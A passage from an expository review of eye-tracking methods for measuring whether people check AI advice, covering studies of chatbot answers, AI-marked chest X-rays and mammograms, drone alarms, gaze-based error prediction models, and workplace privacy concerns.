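Text that appears gradually gives the first lines an advantage in looking time. Suppose a chatbot displays a 20-line answer at one line every two seconds, and the reader accepts it 20 seconds after the last line appears. A reader who ignored the content and spread their gaze evenly over the visible lines would look at the first line for 8.1 seconds and the last for 1 second. Dividing by the time each line was visible (58 and 20 seconds) gives 14 and 5 per cent, so the first line still seems to get almost three times as much attention, because few or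 no other lines were visible at first. An experimenter who puts the seeded error near the end of such an answer should expect readers to look at it less for this reason alone.

When the source is in another window, screen position alone doesn't show which document a person is looking at, because two documents can occupy the same place at different times. In their study of Copilot's mistakes, Tang and colleagues solved this by logging which file was open and how far the programmer had scrolled. Their software could then assign a 286 ms fixation to line 26, column 12 of a particular file. Participants still had to switch between the instructions and the code, which one called annoying. If that discourages people from checking, the layout reduces actual checking as well as measured checking.

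People who write with an AI system often see the same statement twice, in the chat and in their own draft. In *TraceMind* (Mei, Cai and colleagues, 2026), 62 people wrote an announcement or advertisement with a chatbot on the left of the screen and an editable draft on the right. The study's software found each statement wherever it appeared, even after rewording, and worked out when it had been on the screen. Counting only looks at the draft would wrongly mark people as careless if they had already read everything in the chat.

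### Experiments that moved or marked the display

People can miss an automated system's failures even when its display is in the middle of the screen. *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency* (Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, 1997) tested a central display with 12 people who also had to steer and manage fuel by hand. The six whose automation had constant reliability monitored it poorly, while the six whose automation varied in reliability did not. Earlier experiments had found the same pattern with the display at the edge.

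Duley and colleagues (1997) placed the automated task over the manual steering task, and people still missed automation failures. With this layout, anyone who is steering is also looking at the automated task, so dwell time on the two tasks cannot be separated. Dwell time on the automated task can be very high even when the person is not monitoring the automation.

A more targeted change is to mark suspicious places on an image. Matsumoto and colleagues showed three radiologists 180 chest X-rays, of which 120 contained a nodule or larger mass. The radiologists believed that an AI system had drawn boxes on the images. The boxes marked 96 of these lesions correctly and missed 24. Some images, including 12 healthy ones, had a box in the wrong place. The radiologists read every image with the boxes and then, at least two weeks later, without them.

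On the correctly marked images, the radiologists' gaze reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner with the box and stayed on it 1.3 seconds longer. They took 4.9 seconds longer over the whole image, and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. Matsumoto and colleagues interpret this as finding the lesion quickly and then verifying it thoroughly. However, the session with boxes always came first, so the radiologists may have spent less time on the images without boxes because it was their second session.

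The published percentages let us reconstruct how many lesions each radiologist found.

| | Marked lesions found, without boxes | Marked lesions found, with boxes | Missed by the AI, found without boxes | Missed by the AI, found with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 67 of 96 | 80 of 96 | 14 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| Radiologist 2 | 79 of 96 | 95 of 96 | 16 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| Radiologist 3 | 61 of 96 | 82 of 96 | 11 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

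All three radiologists found more of the lesions that had boxes. But Radiologist 2 found 95 of the 96 lesions with boxes and only 2 of the 24 without. This radiologist's total hardly shows the problem, since it rose from 95 to 97 of the 120 lesions.

The gaze measures would not have revealed it either. On the correctly marked images, Radiologist 2's median dwell time on the lesion rose from 0.4 to 1.1 seconds with the boxes, and lung coverage rose from 47 to 53 per cent, so by these measures the boxes made this reader more thorough. The gaze analysis leaves out the images where the AI missed the lesion, so we don't know whether Radiologist 2 never looked at those lesions or looked and dismissed them.

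Marks on mammograms (breast X-rays) had a different effect on coverage. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), 12 radiologists read 150 examinations with and without a commercial AI system. Half of the women had cancer. The system marks suspicious places with circles and diamonds, as Healthcare in Europe's *An additional set of eyes* shows, and gives each place a risk score.

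| Average | Without AI | With AI | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixation time in the lesion region | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |
| Share of the breast covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Time to first fixation on the lesion | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | 0.13 |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | 0.33 |
| Cancers detected | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Healthy cases judged correctly | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |

The radiologists were also better at ranking cancers above healthy cases. Their average score rose from 0.93 to 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gommers and colleagues conclude that the search became more efficient. However, the radiologists may have spent some of the extra second on the lesion reading the marks and scores, and lower coverage is an advantage only if the AI marks the right places.

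Coverage went up with the chest boxes and down with the mammogram marks, but detection, averaged across readers, improved in both experiments. So a change in coverage in either direction is not by itself a sign of better checking.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested what happens when a commercial AI system misses cancers. Ten experienced mammogram readers saw 60 cases without AI, and the same cases with AI six weeks later. Where the AI had missed the cancer, readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. Their fixation rate on these cases fell by only about 6 per cent, from 0.47 to 0.44 per second.

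### Half a degree of error

Even a good tracker is often wrong by about half a degree. At a viewing distance of 65 cm, that is

65 × tan(0.5°) ≈ 0.57 cm

Lines of 12-point text are about half a centimetre apart, so a worker can look at "30 days" while the tracker records the line above or below. For the tracker to record a look at the middle of a line on that line, the spacing must be at least twice the tracker's error, or 1.13 cm (about 32 points at print size). Tang and colleagues used a 20-point font, whose lines would be roughly 0.85 cm apart in print. Larger text makes the measurement more accurate, but less of it fits on the screen, so people scroll more and can compare fewer lines at once.

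The error can also change during a session. *EMTeC*, a collection of eye movements from people reading machine-generated text, calls this vertical drift. Small head movements, watery eyes or changes in pupil size can cause it even after a good calibration. One participant's recorded gaze drifted upward towards the middle of the screen and downward near the bottom, so moving every fixation by the same distance would not have corrected it.

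Changes in pupil size can make an eye tracker record a gaze shift when the gaze hasn't moved, a problem that *The impact of the pupil size artifact on pupil-based eye-tracking data* addresses. Pupils shrink in bright light, so switching from a dark chat window to a white contract could shift the recorded gaze just as a worker starts to check.

Researchers often correct drift with software that assigns each fixation to a line. The simplest method in *Combining automation and expertise* chooses the nearest line, while another groups consecutive fixations and assigns the whole group to the line nearest its average height. Some methods assume that people read in order. *On the Validity and Benefit of Manual and Automated Drift Correction* describes one that looks for the long leftward jumps that usually end a line, and moves down one line after each. Someone who compares a figure in line 12 with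 one in line 3 breaks that assumption, and the software could then record the check as ordinary reading. Researchers can look for such mistakes by hand, as two authors did in *OneStop* for 1,296 fixations from 20 readers.

Another remedy is padding, which extends an area of interest beyond its visible edge. Matsumoto and colleagues added 50 pixels, or about 1.1 degrees, on every side of a lesion. Padding enlarges small areas proportionally more: 50 pixels on each side quadruples the area of a 100 by 100 pixel box but adds only 21 per cent to a 1,000 by 1,000 pixel box. The padded area captures fixations on the lesion that the tracker misplaced, but it also captures fixations that were actually on the surrounding tissue. Lines of text cannot be padded this way because each line's margin would overlap the next line.

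Tracking glasses add another source of error, because software has to work out where each area is as the head moves. Vetter, Nauli and colleagues (2025) compared three automatic methods in *Evaluating Automated Gaze Mapping Across Laboratory and Field Study Settings*. The methods assigned 90 to 97 per cent of the gaze correctly in a laboratory test, about 70 per cent in a flight simulator and between 14 and 77 per cent in a train driver's cab. The laboratory figures are optimistic, because that test used a mouse cursor instead of real eyes. Small areas missed gaze that belonged to them, and large ones risked including irrelevant fixations.

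### Webcams, lost data and the corner of the eye

Webcam trackers are cheaper but less accurate. At a viewing distance of 65 cm, an error of four degrees moves the recorded gaze by 4.5 cm, or about nine lines of ordinary text. A tracker with that error may still show whether someone looked at the left or right half of the screen. Chang and colleagues used large text and wide spacing, and required a score of at least 70 per cent on the calibration test.

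They also flagged 39 of their 83 workers because too little of the recorded gaze fell on the answers or because the workers had viewed too few of the characters. After reading the workers' summaries, they removed 24. Low values on these measures can come from a bad recording or from a good recording of someone who hardly read the answer. A study of how closely people check AI output might therefore remove its least careful participants if it used the same filter.

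Trackers also fail to record gaze when people blink, turn away or look down at a printed contract. Matsumoto and colleagues kept a recording if the tracker had captured more than half of its samples, so four seconds of looking at a lesion could be recorded as only about two. They compared only images with usable recordings from both sessions, which left 74, 79 and 94 of the 96 marked images for the three radiologists.

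Losing more eye-tracking data in one condition than in another can create a false effect. For Radiologist 1, all 96 recordings with boxes were usable, but only 74 without them were. If the tracker also lost more samples in those 74 recordings, it would have underestimated dwell time without boxes and exaggerated the boxes' effect. Reading time measured by the clock doesn't depend on the tracker, and it was also longer with boxes.

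Peripheral vision causes the opposite error, in which someone sees something without looking at it. Peschel and Orquin cite a rule that an object has to be 0.2 degrees larger for every degree between it and the point of gaze to remain equally clear. At ten degrees it has to be two degrees larger, or 2.3 cm at a distance of 65 cm. A red warning box can be large enough, unlike a line of contract text, so a worker may notice the box and act on it even though the eye tracker records no dwell time there.

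### Design remedies and their costs

Nagendran and colleagues moved the four explanations between the corners of the screen from one case to the next. Rotation spreads the effect of position evenly over the explanations, as long as there are enough cases for each arrangement. But participants can't learn where each explanation is, so they spend some of their looking time finding it again. The team also used a 60-inch television to keep the explanations far enough apart for the tracker, and acknowledged that hospitals seldom display patient records that way.

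Giving the AI's advice and the source equal areas and equal numbers of words removes two more differences between them. But people use summaries because they are shorter than the source. An experimenter could show only the relevant clause of the contract, but then participants would not have to find it, and people may be most likely to skip that step of verification.

Logging what was on screen lets researchers distinguish a clause that someone ignored from one that never appeared. Mei and colleagues did this without an eye tracker. However, they needed software that could follow every statement through two changing documents, and participants had to use a laptop with an external mouse. A similar log at work would have to store the text of confidential contracts.

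A stricter approach blurs everything except where the person is looking or pointing the mouse. This largely prevents them from using peripheral vision, so the record misses less of what they saw. It also changes how they work, and people in the dial experiment detected fewer crossings with such a window. If the window follows the gaze, tracker error may make it uncover the wrong line. Displays that reveal information only after a click avoid this problem, but the extra effort can discourage checking.

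Researchers can avoid many of these problems with the design suggested earlier for the chest X-rays, in which half the participants see correct advice and half see wrong advice on an otherwise identical display. This design needs more participants, because someone who has seen one version can't judge the other afresh. It also doesn't show whether the two groups would differ in the same way if the evidence were in another window.

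## Models that infer checking from gaze patterns

Someone may look only briefly at a contract because they know exactly where the relevant clause is or because they have given up searching for it. Dwell time can't distinguish these cases, but where else on the screen the person looked, and in what order, might. Some researchers therefore train models on many gaze measures at once to predict whether a person is checking properly or is about to make a mistake.

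### Reliance on alarms about drones

In *RelEYEance*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied people who monitored drones with an AI system that suggested alarms. Participants could act on a suggestion at once or verify it first, which took time when delays mattered. The researchers call a suitable balance between the two appropriate reliance. People over-rely on the system if they check too little before acting on alarms, and under-rely on it if they check more than the alarms warrant. Checking can take some effort. For example, a similar interface from the same group shows four delivery drones with eight readings each, such as speed and battery level (Klößner, Belo and colleagues, 2026, *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*).

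Wu and colleagues recorded participants' eye movements and built a model from the gaze patterns that accompany verification. These patterns distinguished appropriate reliance from over-reliance and under-reliance, and were related to how well people did the task. In a second user study, the model reliably detected over- and under-reliance while people were still working, early enough for software to show a warning.

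How much we can learn about checking from this depends on where the labels came from. An experimenter can label responses by outcome, counting anyone who accepts a false alarm as over-relying. But Wu and colleagues object that outcomes alone can fail to show whether a person verified the message. Labels that account for verification require evidence of it, and if that evidence is gaze, the model is partly predicting its own input.

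If an experimenter labels a response as over-reliance whenever the participant didn't look at the battery reading, and then gives the model the number of looks at that reading, the model will predict the labels almost perfectly. It will do so even in new participants, and even if those looks never helped anyone reject a false alarm. A second study can therefore show that the model works on new people without showing that the labels were right. The link with task performance is better evidence, as long as the performance score doesn't depend on gaze. A stronger test would be to plant false alarms and see whether the model's score before each response predicts who rejects them.

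In an earlier study, Cao and Huang (2022) found that people who looked longer at an AI suggestion agreed with it more often and felt they relied on it more. Agreement is a behavior measured separately from gaze, but agreeing with a correct suggestion isn't a mistake, so this correlation can't identify over-reliance either.

### Predicting radiologists' errors from how they read

Radiology offers more independent labels, because researchers can compare what a radiologist reported with what the image contains. In *Longitudinal anatomical attention maps for recognizing diagnostic errors from radiologists' eye movements* (Anikina, Ibragimova and colleagues, 2025), four radiologists each read 1,000 chest X-rays and dictated their findings. The researchers counted a reading as wrong if the radiologist mentioned none of the abnormalities present or reported one on a healthy image.

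Their model makes a prediction at each fixation in the reading. It uses the parts of the X-ray that the radiologist has looked at so far, along with measures such as the number of fixations and how much of the lungs they have covered. It gives later predictions more weight because the first few fixations are little help in predicting how a reading will end.

The researchers tested the model on 407 readings of 134 X-rays that were not in its training data. They scored it by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen wrong reading a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

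| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Gaze measures only | 0.694 |
| Best earlier method | 0.776 |
| New model, gaze and image | 0.787 |

The new model classified about 75 per cent of the test readings correctly, while labelling every reading as correct would have scored 57 per cent. The model's lead over the best earlier method is too small to mean much with 407 readings.

The test used new images but the same four radiologists who had supplied the training data, so it doesn't show how well the model would work for other radiologists. It also doesn't show how much of the prediction depends on how people read the X-rays. Some X-rays are hard for everyone, and a model that sees the image could learn to recognise them without using gaze. The gaze-only result has the same problem, because a hard X-ray may draw more fixations from every reader. The test set contains about three readings of each X-ray,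 so the researchers could check whether the model predicts a higher risk of error for the radiologist who was wrong than for colleagues who read the same image correctly.

Readings in which the gaze switched between the lungs more often than the median had about 2.5 times the odds of being wrong, and readings with many fixations also had more errors. In the correct readings, each fixation tended to cover more of the image that had not yet been viewed. Anikina and colleagues interpret this as more efficient searching, though difficult images would produce the same pattern.

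*Collaborative Integration of AI and Human Expertise* (Awasthi, Le and colleagues, 2025) presents CoRaX, a system that acts as a second reader after the radiologist has finished. An image classifier lists the abnormalities it finds on the X-ray, other software lists those in the written report, and CoRaX flags anything that appears only in the first list. It detects these misses without gaze data, then uses the gaze recording to work out which part of the image the radiologist should look at again.

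The team tested CoRaX by deleting findings from the reports on 271 X-rays. In one version they deleted 93 of 332 findings at random. CoRaX flagged 71 of them, with 9 false flags, and scored 63 per cent for pointing to the right region. In the other version they deleted the 146 findings marked as uncertain. CoRaX flagged 115 of those, with 10 false flags, and scored 58 per cent for region.

These were not real misses, because the findings came from the original reports and the gaze recordings show people who had noticed the abnormality and were about to mention it. In Kundel's study, some radiologists who missed a nodule had never looked at it, and in such cases CoRaX would have no gaze data there to use. No radiologist used the system in the test. Instead, the team counted a flag as accepted if it matched the original report. Running CoRaX with the gaze data removed would show how much the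 eye tracker contributes.

### High accuracy and mostly false alarms

In *Eyes Can't Always Tell*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked 54 participants to each judge 12 factual claims from written evidence: four without AI, four with correct AI advice and four with wrong advice. To test their models on new people, they trained them on the gaze and pupil data of 53 participants, tested them on the remaining one, and repeated this for each participant.

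Participants' decisions were right about 79 per cent of the time, so a program that always predicted "right" would have been about 79 per cent accurate. Most of the models did no better, at 78 or 79 per cent, though Sun and colleagues take this accuracy as a sign that gaze carries robust information about whether a decision is right. The AUC was between 0.49 and 0.62, and always predicting "right" would give 0.5. A model that used only questionnaire answers, such as age and experience with AI, reached 0.64.

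Overall accuracy is even less informative when errors are rare. Suppose a company's workers accept 10,000 AI answers, 100 of which are wrong and unchecked. A gaze model prompts the worker in 80 per cent of these 100 cases and gives no prompt in 90 per cent of the others.

| | Model prompts | Model stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked error | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Anything else | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
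| Total | 1,070 | 8,930 | 10,000 |

The model is right in 8,990 of 10,000 cases, or 90 per cent, but only 80 of its 1,070 prompts, about 7 per cent, concern an unchecked error. If a fifth of the cases were unchecked errors, as in many experiments, two-thirds of the same model's prompts would be justified.

The chest X-ray model has the same problem. Errors made up 43 per cent of its test readings, compared with 19 per cent in training. If it flags roughly three-quarters of errors and wrongly flags a quarter of correct readings, about 69 per cent of its alarms in the test were right. In a clinic where 4 per cent of readings are wrong, about 11 per cent of its alarms would be right.

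Prompts to check can be worth following even if most are false alarms. In the earlier figures for the contract, a check takes three minutes and catches 80 per cent of errors, and a missed error wastes two hours. Following all 1,070 prompts would take about 54 hours and catch 64 errors, which would save 128 hours. Checking all 10,000 answers would take 500 hours and save 160. But the prompts only save time if people keep following them, and a worker who finds nothing wrong after 13 out of 14 prompts may well stop.

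### One gaze pattern with several meanings

Some false alarms occur because gaze is ambiguous, as Danry, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) found in *From Gaze to Guidance*. Their 36 participants read short passages while wearing eye-tracking glasses. Every half second, a language model received a camera image with a dot where the person was looking and identified the word or object there. It then used the list of these words and objects to infer what the reader had struggled with, and a voice assistant offered help after the passage. For comparison, every participant also used an assistant that predicted the difficulties from the text alone.

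Participants answered 96 per cent of the recall questions correctly with the gaze-aware assistant and 89 per cent with the other. They also rated the gaze-aware assistant's analysis as more accurate, at 5.5 against 4.3 out of 7. So gaze helped the assistant find where people needed help, at least in texts of medium difficulty.

But several participants said the system had treated rereading or skimming as a sign of trouble. One had reread the parts they understood best, and another had skimmed a passage because they already knew the topic. A third had been comparing two terms, and the assistant offered to define each one. This last mistake matters most for measuring scrutiny, because the system treated a comparison as confusion. Danry and colleagues conclude that the same pattern can reflect confusion, verification, familiarity, fatigue or a deliberate reading strategy. The half-second interval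 probably contributed to these errors, since it is about twice as long as an average reading fixation.

The researchers propose having the assistant ask readers about their gaze. For example, it can mention that the reader paused at a term and ask whether the term was unclear or the reader was connecting it to something else. However, answering takes attention, and the researchers expect such questions to become a burden during the task.

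### Prompts at the moment of a skipped check

Tracking gaze while a person is still working lets software warn them before a mistake does harm. If a worker moves to the "accept" button without looking at the contract, the software could prompt them to compare the notice period first. This requires only evidence that someone did not look, which is the more dependable kind of gaze evidence.

Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) tried a rule of this kind in *Eyes on the Mission*. Twenty-five students, most of them in military training, protected a simulated convoy while watching several large displays. When something critical changed, such as the loss of a drone, the system showed a message or a blinking box if the eye tracker indicated that the participant hadn't noticed within three seconds. Everyone did one trial with these cues and one without.

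Participants performed better with the cues (p = 0.013), but only those who did the trial without cues first clearly improved. Practice could explain this difference. That group had both the cues and the benefit of practice in their second trial, while the other group had the cues in the first trial and the benefit of practice in the second, and scored about the same in both. Averaging the two groups largely removes the effect of practice, so the cues probably did help.

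It is less clear whether the eye tracker helped, because the comparison trial had no cues. Showing everyone the same messages after three seconds might have worked just as well. Jei and colleagues also report that 88 per cent of participants said they hadn't noticed the cues. The researchers present this as a sign that the cues were unobtrusive, but it makes it harder to explain how the cues improved performance.

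In Danry and colleagues' pilot sessions, an assistant that interrupted people while they read often did so at bad moments and frustrated them, even when it had correctly identified their difficulty. The researchers therefore moved the help to the end of the passage. A prompt about an unchecked summary could similarly wait until the worker presses "accept".

Klößner and colleagues want software to learn when an alert is worth the interruption. Their program chooses which drone readings to highlight. It loses points when the user's knowledge is out of date. It also loses points for every highlight, because they worry about floods of alarms and about users who stop responding after too many false ones. So far, they have tested it only on simulated users. The simulation assumes that a user who looks at a reading then knows its value, which isn't true of pilots who look at a wrong mode label and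 accept it. An alert system built this way would not alert users who had looked at a reading but failed to take it in.

### Moving a model to another screen

Because layout changes where people look, a model trained on one display may wrongly infer a change in checking when only the layout has changed. Prompts can cause the same error. Wu and Feit (2025), in *Understanding and Predicting Temporal Visual Attention Influenced by Dynamic Highlights*, note that highlights guide attention but can also disrupt it, so a system that uses highlights as prompts alters the gaze patterns it uses to infer checking.

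One way to handle changes in position is to record what people look at instead of where it is on the screen. Anikina and colleagues matched their image patches to anatomy, so each patch always covered the same part of the chest. When they rotated and rescaled the test images slightly, the AUC fell by less than 0.01, compared with 0.03 to 0.04 for an ordinary grid. Software that logs which text is on the screen does the same for documents. This approach accounts for position, but not for the effects of size, wording or a source in another window.

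The relationship between gaze and correct decisions also depends on whether the advice is right. In the study by Sun and colleagues, looks at the advice mattered more for predicting correct decisions when the advice was right, and looks at the evidence mattered more when it was wrong. They suggest adding the situation as an input to the model, or using a separate model for each situation. This is practical when the situations differ in whether advice is present, but if an employer already knew that a piece of advice was wrong, eye tracking would be unnecessary.

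### Workers whose eyes are on record

Employers could also use gaze to judge how well people do their jobs. *Automated Gaze-based Behavioral Segmentation and Temporal Representation for Bridge Inspection* (2026) proposes using inspectors' eye movements to give feedback to trainees and to document the quality of inspections. The measures include how much of the structure an inspector covered and how often they returned to the same place.

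People can learn to score well on such a measure without checking carefully. An inspector can sweep their gaze over every part of a bridge without examining any of it, and an office worker can rest their eyes on the contract for four seconds before pressing "accept". The bridge study partly guards against this by using gaze to supplement the record of defects found, so someone who looks everywhere but misses planted defects would stand out.

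Secrecy about what the software looks for would make it harder to game, but it conflicts with protecting workers' privacy. Danry and colleagues warn that eye tracking can reveal sensitive information unrelated to the task, especially when combined with video from a wearable camera, which may also capture other people. They recommend telling users what the system senses and infers, keeping as little raw data as possible and letting users decide when the system is on. An employee may not feel free to switch it off if coworkers leave it on. Deleting names from the recordings doesn't fully protect employees, because eye movements can help identify a person.

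An employer could reduce these risks by processing the gaze data on the worker's own computer and keeping only a record of whether the worker looked at the relevant clause. In many cases a camera isn't needed, because software could give the same prompt based on a log of whether the worker opened the contract.
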